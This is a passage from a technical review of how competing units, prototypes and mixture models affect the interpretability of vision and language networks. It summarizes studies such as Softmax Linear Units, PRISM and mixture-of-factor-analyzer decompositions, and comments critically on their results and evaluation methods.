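Capsules, unlike slots, are supposed to have fixed meanings, so that a particular capsule always stands for a face. Locatello and colleagues proved that reordering the slots' starting values only reorders the outputs in the same way. The third slot may hold a red cube in one image and a blue ball in the next, and a different random start can change which object it holds in the same image. Because a slot has no fixed meaning, slots can't be monosemantic units, however well they separate objects.

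For a given image, a person can read the shares to see which locations contributed to each slot. The shares can also have a causal role by design. When a shared classifier predicts each object's properties from its slot alone, a wrong prediction about the blue ball must come from the ball's slot, and a person can check whether that slot also took in part of the cube. This is useful for finding errors, but the shares don't give the complete source of a prediction. Each feature from the backbone already mixes information from neighbouring locations, and Locatello and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish how well the shares explain a network's predictions.

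Segmentation models such as Meta's Segment Anything, which was trained on a very large collection of outlined objects, weaken the case for using slots on photographs. They can outline the objects directly, and an ordinary network can then process each object separately, so later layers get the same kind of visible grouping without competition between slots. However, slots need no outlines for training and can learn a grouping that suits a particular task. These advantages matter most for data where nobody has drawn the outlines.

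Neither method shows what the numbers describing each separated object mean. *LinSlot* (2026) tries to divide each slot into blocks for attributes such as colour and shape. Unlike slots, the blocks would keep the same meaning from image to image. Its theorem establishes that the blocks are unique up to reordering and a shift, provided that the slots are already fixed, the functions that combine the blocks are piecewise linear, and the slot has enough dimensions to hold all the blocks. The theorem also requires that no attribute's number of clusters be the product of two others'. Otherwise, an attribute with six values might be confused with a combination of a two-valued attribute and a three-valued one, much as different stacks of mixtures can produce the same six clusters.

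## Experiments with competition but no full generative model

Many networks have units that compete but don't model their input. If these units are as readable as those in competitive generative layers, the generative part isn't needed for readability. Kortylewski and colleagues tested generative training, but they measured robustness rather than readability, so their results don't show whether it is needed.

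### Blocks with one winner

In a local winner-take-all layer, the units form small blocks. Each unit computes an ordinary weighted sum, the unit with the largest sum in its block outputs that sum, and the others output zero. If two blocks have sums of (3, 1) and (−2, −5), the layer's output is (3, 0, −2, 0). The second block has a winner even though both its sums are negative, because winning, like having a high responsibility, depends only on how a unit compares with its competitors.

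Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, measured how much information the set of active units carries. They trained networks to classify MNIST digits and recorded which units in the last hidden layer were active for each image, ignoring how active they were. They then classified each test image by looking up the images with the most similar patterns. Besides winner-take-all layers, they tested maxout layers, where each block outputs only its largest sum, and ReLU layers, which they regard as a competition between each unit and the fixed value zero.

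| Hidden layers | Errors of the whole network on 10,000 images | Errors using only which units were active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 161 | 158 |
| Winner-take-all | 142 | 154 |
| Maxout | 116 | 131 |

On MNIST, the pattern of active units contained almost all of the networks' information about the digit. The pattern alone worked less well for harder images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a maxout network's error rate rose from 34.5% to 43.6% when only the pattern was available.

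These results concern patterns over a whole layer, which had 1,000 units in the ReLU network that Srivastava and colleagues plotted. They don't show that any single unit has a meaning we can name. They also don't favor competition over an ordinary network, because ReLU layers gave the same result as explicit blocks.

The design is far from a generative model, since backpropagation trains the weights to classify and nothing makes a unit's weights resemble the inputs for which it wins. Still, Srivastava and colleagues saw a resemblance between the networks' training and competitive learning. In the first few passes through the data, a typical unit switched on or off for up to 20% of the images from one pass to the next. That share soon fell below 5%, so each image kept roughly the same set of active units while those units improved.

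### Random winners and text labels

*Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (Panousis, Antoniadis and Chatzis, 2022) uses blocks of units in which the winner is drawn at random, with probabilities given by a softmax over the units' weighted sums. These probabilities have the same form as the responsibilities in a mixture of equally wide Gaussians, but the network has no model of the input, and the choice of winner helps to predict the label.

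In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) put such blocks into image transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained two transformers, with 5 million and 22 million parameters, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Units per block | Share of units active | Accuracy, 5 million parameters | Accuracy, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | varies | 72.2% | 77.0% |
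| 2 | 50% | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% | not reported |
| 12 | 8.3% | not reported | 77.0% |
| 16 | 6.2% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| 24 | 4.1% | 70.5% | not reported |

With only 4% of its units active, the smaller network therefore lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A convolutional network trained to recognise scenes lost more, falling from 52.3% to 49.5% with eight units per block.

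To label the units, Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to thousands of images, and used CLIP to score how well each word or phrase in a long list fitted the same images. They gave each unit the word or phrase whose scores best followed its responses. They then measured how similar these labels were to the names of the ImageNet classes, using two text models and eight combinations of images and phrases.

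Under the same rule for matching phrases to units, the network with 16 units per block scored higher than the ordinary one in all 16 comparisons, but the gains were small. With the 20,000 most common English words as labels, for example, similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.646 on one text model and from 0.176 to 0.193 on the other. Under a second matching rule, the competitive network scored lower in three of the 16 comparisons, although Panousis and Chatzis describe its advantage as consistent.

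They also measured the share of units that received exactly the right class name. It averaged 78.3% for the network with 16 units per block and 78.0% for the ordinary one. This test covers only the output units, each of which is trained to represent one class, so it provides little evidence about the units that compete. The ten-percentage-point gain that the paper highlights comes from comparing a competitive transformer with a ResNet-50, an ordinary network of a different design.

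The clearer benefit is that a person has fewer units to examine. In the last block of layers, 48 of 768 units are active for each image when units compete in blocks of 16. The ordinary network had 757 active units for one example image, but that figure exaggerates the difference. The network's activation function, GELU, outputs a small negative number where ReLU would output zero, and the weakest "active" units in the example all had the value −0.17, close to GELU's minimum.

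For the same image, the most active units in the network with 16 units per block had labels such as "fluffy/white appearance", "large/fluffy white dog" and "egret". In the network with eight units per block, the second most active unit was labeled "a cucumber plant". A short list of active units is easier to check, but its labels can still be wrong.

Panousis and Chatzis came close to varying only competition, because they replaced only the activation function and kept the number of parameters the same. However, they also left out several of the training-image distortions used in the original recipe for these transformers. Their results suggest that competition makes labels slightly more apt with little loss of accuracy.

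### Groups assigned by category

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports monosemantic units without any constraint on how many are active. Its three-layer network is trained on CLIP's representations of images. Each layer has a separate group of units for every broad image category, with about 300 categories for ImageNet, and the image's category label determines which group processes it. The groups therefore don't compete for the image, and unlike a competitive generative layer, the design has no generative model.

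Each layer learns without an error signal from the layers above. It receives the sum of two images' representations and computes its "goodness", the average squared output of the active group. Training raises the goodness when both images come from the same category and lowers it otherwise. One image in every mismatched pair comes from outside the group's category, so the groups learn what separates the categories. Tang and colleagues argue instead that a group never encounters other categories and must therefore discover distinctions within its own.

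To score a unit, the researchers collected the 20 images that activated it most. A language model captioned these images and then wrote a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common. Two language models judged from the captions whether each image fitted the explanation. On average, about 83% of the images fitted, and the two models agreed on 91% of the images.

This is weak evidence that the units are monosemantic. Tang and colleagues scored only units whose top images were already similar according to CLIP. The judges saw the images used to produce the explanation and none that left the unit inactive. A vague explanation such as "an outdoor scene" could therefore score well for a unit that responds to many things. There is no score on the same test for a sparse autoencoder or an untrained network.

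The most interesting observation is that the units seemed to become more abstract with depth. A first-layer unit responded to eggnog, a second-layer unit to chains, knots, padlocks and other things that fasten, and a third-layer unit to images with water in the background. The evidence is a set of selected examples.

### Softmax linear units

Language models have supplied more careful tests. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers alternate with feedforward layers, whose units often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this by making the feedforward units compete. The researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They replaced the activation function with

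output = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of the units' weighted sums. Sums of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so large values suppress small ones. Sums of (1, 1, 1, 1) become 0.25 each, so a pattern spread evenly over many units shrinks, whereas a single strong unit keeps almost all of its activity. The units learn only to help predict the next token and don't describe the layer's input.

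On its own, the change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that subtracts the average of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With it, the new models performed as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

At each of five model sizes, the researchers drew 60 units at random from an ordinary model and 60 from a softmax linear model. Some of the researchers rated the units themselves, but they saw them in random order without knowing which model each came from. A rater spent one or two minutes per unit reading about 20 passages on which it was strongly active, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

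In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or about five units out of 60. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's units may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without the softmax. Its share of interpretable units was about halfway between those of the other two models, so the normalization may account for part of the gain. In a note added after publication, they say they have become more pessimistic about this measure. It relies on strong activations, and a unit with one clear meaning when it is very active can have several others when it is less active.

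### How suppressed features got through

Elhage and colleagues believe the extra LayerNorm restored the models' performance partly by undoing the suppression. The table shows how this works in a layer with four units, leaving out the learned scaling that normally follows the normalization.

| Weighted sums | After the softmax linear unit | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
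| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The raters judged units by the values in the middle column, but the rest of the network receives the values in the last column. Someone who collects the strongest activations would find the first input and miss the second, although the rest of the network receives the same signal for both.

The algebra makes the problem more general. A softmax divides every unit's exponential by the same total, and LayerNorm gives the same result whatever common factor multiplies its inputs. The total therefore cancels:

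LayerNorm(x × softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

In a mixture model, the units compete only through that total. In these networks, it changes the numbers that people inspect but not what the network computes. LayerNorm does make the units depend on one another, but it preserves faint patterns that the softmax would have suppressed.

One author looked for such hidden features in a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" and "right" after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blind, so this check was less careful than the main experiment.

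The same problem could occur in any competitive layer, including one with a full generative model. Competition makes the losing units' outputs small, but the next layer can still use them. A weight of 50 turns a responsibility of 0.02 into a contribution of 1, and a normalization can amplify a whole pattern of small values. Because people tend to judge units by their large outputs, each unit can appear to have one meaning while the network relies on information that nobody has examined. One way to check is to set the small outputs to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Layers that give losing units an output of exactly zero, such as winner-take-all blocks, avoid this particular problem.

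### One active unit with two meanings

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report another set of experiments at Anthropic, in which individual units still had several meanings even when models were trained with only one active unit at a time. They attribute this to the loss function.

Their example has four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise guesses among three tokens. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. This loss is lower when the unit has two meanings.

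Bricken and colleagues add that squared error doesn't necessarily have this problem. The table shows their calculation repeated with both losses, once with equally common inputs and once with A making up 40% of the inputs and each of the others 20%. For squared error, the target is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three.

| Loss | On for A only | On for A and B |
|---|---|---|
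| Cross-entropy, equally common inputs | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Squared error, equally common inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy, A more common | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Squared error, A more common | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Fitting equally wide Gaussians with hard competition amounts to minimizing the squared error between each input and the winner's mean. A layer trained this way has less incentive to merge unrelated inputs than one trained only to predict the next token, which is the best theoretical reason in these studies to think that a generative model could matter. The incentive doesn't disappear, because merging unrelated inputs does as well as keeping them separate when the inputs are equally common, and a mixture with fewer components than concepts has to merge some of the concepts.

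Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders with squared error after training the language model.

### Changing only the number of active units

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) is more encouraging about competition. It describes 35 small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The models all had five layers and used the same random seed and order of training data. They differed only in the number of feedforward units and in how many of these could be active for each token. The limit works as in Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder, but the network learns only to predict the next token and has no model of its input.

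A language model described each of 100 random units in every model tested, based on the passages that activated the unit most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Units per layer | Active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
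| Ordinary, same prediction loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |

The first two models differ only in the limit on active units, so comparing them isolates the effect of competition. The comparison shows that competition can make units much easier to describe, even without a generative model. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer to predict as well as the narrower ordinary model.

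Part of the gain may come from the test. With eight of 8,192 units active, an average unit responds to about one token in 1,000, and telling such rare cases from random passages is easier than describing a unit that is active much of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how the units affect the model's predictions. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. When they set all but 11 feedforward units to zero, the probability was still 95% of its original value. One of the 11 seemed to stand for hunger. Forcing its activity to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, as expected if the unit stands for hunger. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer units were enough to reproduce the prediction equally well, and the median was 12.

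*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts language models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Units inside these subnetworks have fewer unrelated meanings than those in ordinary feedforward layers. Despite their name, these models do not describe their input with a mixture. Explicit competition may not be necessary for units to specialize either. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) finds that many units in ordinary trained networks have weights that line up with the mean of a single cluster of inputs and with the direction that predicts the output within that cluster. Many of these units, but not all, respond mainly to their cluster.

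### Prototype channels in place of attention

Two language models from 2026 bring back prototypes. The Prototype Transformer, which Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) present in *Prototype Transformer*, replaces each attention layer with 32 channels, each with its own learned prototype vector:

1. The layer compares every token's vector with the 32 prototypes, and a softmax over the prototypes gives shares that sum to one.
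2. Each channel keeps a running average of the tokens it has received, weighted by these shares.
3. The current token compares itself with the prototypes again, through a separate learned transformation, and reads a weighted combination of the channels.

At position i, channel k contains

Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) sⱼₖ V(xⱼ) / Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) sⱼₖ

where the sums run over earlier positions j, sⱼₖ is channel k's share of token j, and V is a learned projection. The number βₖ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older tokens count less. If it is 0.9, a token's influence halves about every 6.6 positions.

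Apart from the projection and the discount for age, this average has the form of the M-step in EM. EM would then move the prototype to the average. Here the average goes into the channel, and the prototype stays where it is. Backpropagation sets the prototypes to help predict the next token. A prototype therefore determines which tokens a channel collects but need not resemble them, and it defines no probability density. Yordanov and colleagues expect the channels to specialize anyway, because a channel that averaged unrelated meanings would blur them.

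The largest Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. A transformer with ordinary attention and the same training reached 25.8, and Mamba, whose computation also grows only in proportion to the length of the text, reached 26.5. However, a language model acting as judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing to the ordinary transformer's.

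To measure interpretability, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most activated each prototype. The model rated from 1 to 10 how clearly one theme stood out, and counted the unrelated themes.

| Units | Clarity of the main theme | Number of unrelated themes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| SAE features from the ordinary transformer | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads of the ordinary transformer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
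| Null baseline | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The prototypes scored best, but their lead over the SAE was small compared with the standard deviation between units, which was about 1.9. An average of nearly four themes in ten texts is also far from monosemantic, and Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting the labels too much. The experiment compares whole architectures, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the competition.

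They tested the labels by disrupting prototypes. Disrupting one that seemed to stand for "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" by 3.1% on average and by as much as 16.6% in one sentence. Disrupting a "male" prototype raised that probability by up to 17%, and disrupting a neutral one made almost no difference. Disrupting a "New Zealand" prototype lowered the probability of that name by 10% on average. Perplexity on the test sentences usually changed by less than 1%. The prototypes have roughly the roles their labels suggest, but the small average effects mean that other parts of the network carry most of the same information.

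### Prototypes tied to training examples

PRISM, which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prototype Language Models*, comes closer to a generative model. It keeps an ordinary transformer up to its last hidden layer, which gives a vector z for each position in the text. PRISM compares z with thousands of prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones and weights each by its cosine similarity aᵢ to z. The weighted sum of these prototypes pᵢ is an approximate reconstruction of z, and the remainder is a residual r. The output matrix W then turns everything into scores for the next token:

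scores = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢ Wpᵢ

Each term Wpᵢ is a fixed list of the tokens that the prototype favors, so a person can read the prototype as words even though it is a vector in a deep layer. For the TinyStories sentence "it can be fixed with a little", one active prototype favored "bit" and another favored "love", "care" and "creativity".

The model that Ley and colleagues call a sparse, non-negative mixture of prototypes is a multiple-cause model rather than a mixture model, and is closer to sparse coding. Depending on the version, between 8 and 256 prototypes are active together. Their weights don't sum to one, and no prototype defines a probability density.

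The decomposition also never changes a prediction by itself. The residual r is whatever the prototypes leave over, so the terms always add up to Wz, the same result as an ordinary output layer. The prototypes affect the network only through training, where extra loss terms shrink the residual and tie the prototypes to real data. In the standard TinyStories model, removing the prototypes' contribution ruined the predictions, but removing the residual also increased the loss by 0.64, which nearly doubles the perplexity. The prototypes alone therefore leave out a substantial part of the computation.

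Two clustering terms tie the prototypes to data. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar token vector in the current batch, and the other pulls each token vector towards its most similar prototype. The second works much like hard competitive learning, except that competitive learning moves only the units, while PRISM's network can also move the token vectors towards the prototypes.

Three of the four authors have ties to Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models. Giang Nguyen and Julius Adebayo are there, and Dan Ley, who is also at Harvard, began the work as an intern at the company.

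### Scale, attribution and suppression

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The table compares these models with ordinary transformers after 10 billion training tokens, using perplexity and average accuracy on seven language-understanding tests.

| Parameters and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
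|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

With equal data, PRISM was within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary model or very slightly above it, as Ley and colleagues state, but its perplexity was always worse. They trained the largest PRISM on up to 50 billion tokens and the ordinary models on 10 billion. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM was still 2.9 points behind the ordinary model after 20 billion tokens and needed all 50 billion to overtake it, at 49.75%.

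PRISM is mainly for training data attribution, which means finding the training examples that most influenced an output. Standard methods estimate how a small change in the weight of each example would alter the trained model, which is slow because every parameter may matter. PRISM uses only the prototypes and stores a short record of the ones each training token activated. In a test on a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters, PRISM was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a leading approximate method. Most of the gain comes from the stored records, since PRISM without them was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC.

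The fast version of PRISM recovered roughly 80% of the top-ranked training sequences found by the slower version, and its rankings overlapped considerably with EK-FAC's. Agreement with another approximation doesn't prove that either is correct. A direct test would be to remove the examples PRISM identifies, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step.

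Their suppression test used the model with 1.6 billion parameters. They searched the prototypes' word lists for sexual terms, flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and reduced their contribution while the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model's rating of sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its rating of text quality hardly changed.

This result is practical, but it shows less about the prototypes' normal role than a simple deletion would. The intervention subtracted five times each flagged prototype's contribution, so it removed the prototype's support for certain words and also pushed the model away from them. Because the prototypes were chosen by keyword, lowering the scores of the same words directly might have worked about as well.

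In another experiment, Ley and colleagues adjusted the weights of active prototypes to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy on four tests rose by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the same procedure with an SAE. More than half of the total gain came from the test of easy science questions.

### Varying the clustering alone

Ley and colleagues also came closest to directly testing the generative part. They trained TinyStories models that each had 1,024 prototypes with 16 active at a time, and varied only the strength of the clustering terms. The first measure in the table is how close a typical prototype comes to a real token vector, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is how far down the active prototypes' word lists the correct next token appears, so a lower number means more specific prototypes.

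| Clustering | Prediction loss | Closeness to real tokens | Rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.244 | 0.18 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 1.245 | 0.94 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.251 | 0.99 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 1.273 | 1.00 | 11.7 |

The fall in rank is more informative than the rise in closeness, because one of the clustering terms rewards almost exactly that rise, while no loss term rewards a lower rank. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the main prototype's top words were "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "cakes" with standard clustering. Tying prototypes to the data therefore seems to make them more specific, with almost no harm to prediction unless the clustering is strong.

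The model without clustering still had some generative training, because it learned to reconstruct the hidden vector from its prototypes, as a sparse autoencoder does. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of placing prototypes near real data when the network already has a decoder, but not whether competing units need a model of the input at all.

Stronger competition also helped. With standard clustering, cutting the number of active prototypes from 16 to 8 lowered the rank from 15.4 to 5.3. Neither comparison included human judgements of the prototypes, so a prototype with a more specific word list might still stand for several things in the texts that activate it.

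## Mixture models fitted to trained language models

The networks described so far were built with competing units. Researchers can also record the activations of a trained network and fit a mixture model to them. This post hoc method doesn't change the network, so it can't reduce its accuracy. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues did this with two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, in *From Directions to Regions* (ICML, 2026).

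A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for this job, describes an activation using directions that have the same meaning wherever the activation lies. A mixture model instead describes an activation by the region that contains it and its offset from the region's centre, much as someone might locate a house by its city and its distance and direction from the city's centre.

### The mixture of factor analyzers

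At each token, Llama-3.1-8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer. A Gaussian in that many dimensions needs about 8.4 million numbers for its covariance matrix, which is far too many to learn for thousands of components. A mixture of factor analyzers avoids this by letting each component vary freely in only a few directions. Component k generates an activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The mean μₖ, or centroid, is the centre of the region. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in that region mainly vary, and z holds one standard Gaussian number for each loading. The noise ε is independent in every dimension, and its variances, Ψ, are the same for all components. The covariance of component k is therefore

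Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

With ten loadings, Wₖ has 40,960 entries. The density of an activation and the responsibility of component k have the same form as in any Gaussian mixture:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

The best estimate of the activation's position within region k is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

where I is the identity matrix. The reconstruction of the activation adds up the centroids and offsets, weighted by responsibility:

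x̂ = Σₖ rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

When one component has nearly all the responsibility, this is just one centroid plus one offset.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and two equally common components have centroids at (10, 0) and (16, 0). The first has the loading (2, 0), which stretches its region horizontally, and the second has the loading (0, 2), which stretches its region vertically. The noise variance is one. The activation (13, 0) is equally far from both centroids, but the first component gets a responsibility of 0.97 because it has more horizontal variance. Its estimated offset is (2.4, 0), which leaves 0.6 as noise.

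The axes within a subspace can rotate without changing the fit, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole rather than its individual loadings.

### Fitting the mixtures

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components at each of two layers in each model. They chose layers 6 and 18 in Gemma and layers 8 and 22 in Llama, which are about one third and two thirds of the way through. Every component had ten loadings. They fitted each mixture to 100 million activations recorded on The Pile, a large collection of text. The largest Llama mixtures have about 1.4 billion parameters in their centroids and loadings, and an average of about 3,000 activations per component.

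Training used gradient descent on the likelihood, not EM, so the starting point matters. The first centroids were the cluster centres from k-means run on 4 million activations. Compared with these, completely random starting centroids took longer to train, fitted the data worse and ended up closer together, an average of 72 apart instead of 108. Starting from randomly chosen activations was quicker than k-means but also gave a worse fit.

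### Narrow and broad regions

Some regions were narrow, containing a single token, such as "National", in various contexts. Others were broad, covering a theme such as films or emotions. The table gives three of the paper's examples, with some of the words that became more likely when the researchers moved an activation towards the centroid or along a loading.

| Region | Centroid | Three loadings |
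|---|---|---|
| Film and fiction genres (Llama, broad) | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy, RPG; television, series; detective, spy |
| "National" (Llama, narrow) | Association, Institute, Museum | Register, Historic; League, Football; Committee, Congress |
| "Developing" (Gemma, narrow) | methodologies, rapidly, scalable | symptoms, leukemia; countries, nations; prophylactic, assays |

In these examples, the offset captures variation that a flat mixture would need extra components to represent. One region for "developing" covers developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. However, the examples are selected, and the researchers warn that a single loading may not align with the main way a region varies.

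To classify a larger sample, they gave GPT-5-mini 25 contexts with high likelihood under each region. As the number of components grew, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, whereas most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 components. Gemma's activations therefore seem to cluster more by token and Llama's more by meaning. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture, such as in normalization and attention, may be partly responsible, but they did not test this.

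The labels for regions are more reliable than those for loadings. Three people and GPT-5-mini agreed on whether each of 29 regions was narrow or broad, but this was an easy task, because people were told to call a region narrow if its examples shared the same token. There was less agreement on whether the variation along each of 58 loadings was semantic or syntactic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.29 between people and 0.44 between GPT-5-mini and people. The finding that larger mixtures have more semantic loadings is therefore less certain.

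Many concepts also cover several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The researchers took 670 components from the mixtures with 8,000 components and asked a language model whether each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. For 61% of the components, at least one neighbour shared the theme, and for 20%, all three did. The researchers did not report how often randomly chosen components share a theme. A region with a clear label can cover only part of a concept, and the size of that part depends partly on how many components the researchers chose.

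### Comparing regions with SAE features

To compare the mixture directly with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method. They labelled every part as interpretable or not, then calculated the interpretable parts' share of the total length. The average share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the SAEs. By count, an average of 75% of an SAE's active features were not directly interpretable from the context.

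The two methods were evaluated with different tests. Graduate students judged the mixture's offset by looking at the activation's nearest neighbours within its region. The offset passed if the activation and these neighbours shared a concept that was weak or missing among the most distant points in the region. For an SAE feature, a language model read the feature's description from the public database Neuronpedia, and the feature passed if the model judged that the description related to the context. A feature with a clear meaning could therefore fail because its description was poor.

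The score favors the mixture in two other ways. A centroid includes the average of all activations, which carries no information about the particular text but adds to the length of an interpretable part. An SAE usually stores this average in a separate constant, which the score leaves out. The score also omits whatever a method fails to reconstruct. The result is good evidence that the mixture's descriptions are shorter and that their two main parts usually make sense, but it doesn't show that regions are three times as interpretable as SAE features.

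### How much the mixture leaves out

The next table shows each method's average squared error in reconstructing activations from Wikipedia text. The k-means baseline replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centroids, and the mixture also has 32,000 components.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
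| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

The local subspaces clearly help, since k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error at every size and layer. The researchers write that SAEs had lower error than the mixture in every setting, but their figures show that the mixture had lower error at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means had less than a quarter of the SAE's error, which suggests a problem with that SAE or the way they applied it.

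*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for a mixture of factor analyzers fitted to layer 19 of the same Llama model. The mixture explained about 55% of the variance in the activations, compared with 84% to 96% for the paper's SAEs. The studies used different layers and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a mixture can evidently leave out much of what an activation contains.

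Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture also reconstructs unfamiliar activations badly, since some component gets the credit even when none fits well.

### Why labels can't show what the network uses

A mixture can describe activations well without matching the units that the network computes with. It is trained only to give the activations high probability, regardless of how later layers use them. Suppose the activations in a region vary widely in one direction that later layers don't use, and slightly in another that determines the next word. With only one loading, the mixture would use it for the first direction and model the second as noise. Someone who read the texts from that region could label the first direction accurately and never notice the second.

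The regions also depend on the text used for fitting, because common kinds of text get more components. Labels can't reveal these problems, so interventions are better evidence.

### Swapping part of an activation

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark called MIB, which tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. In a typical test, researchers run the model on prompts about two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and replace part of the activation for Paris with the same part from Tokyo. If that part carries only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. Three of the tasks concern continents, languages and countries, and a fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

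Desiderata-based masking (DBM) is a supervised method for choosing which parts to swap. The benchmark's designers applied it to SAE features and to the raw coordinates of the activations, and Shafran and colleagues later applied it to the mixture's centroids and loadings. The DBM column below shows the version with raw coordinates, a strong supervised baseline. DAS, also supervised, learns new directions for each task.

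| Model and task | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
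| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. These results are better evidence than the labels, because a part that carried the wrong information would score badly even if its description seemed sensible.

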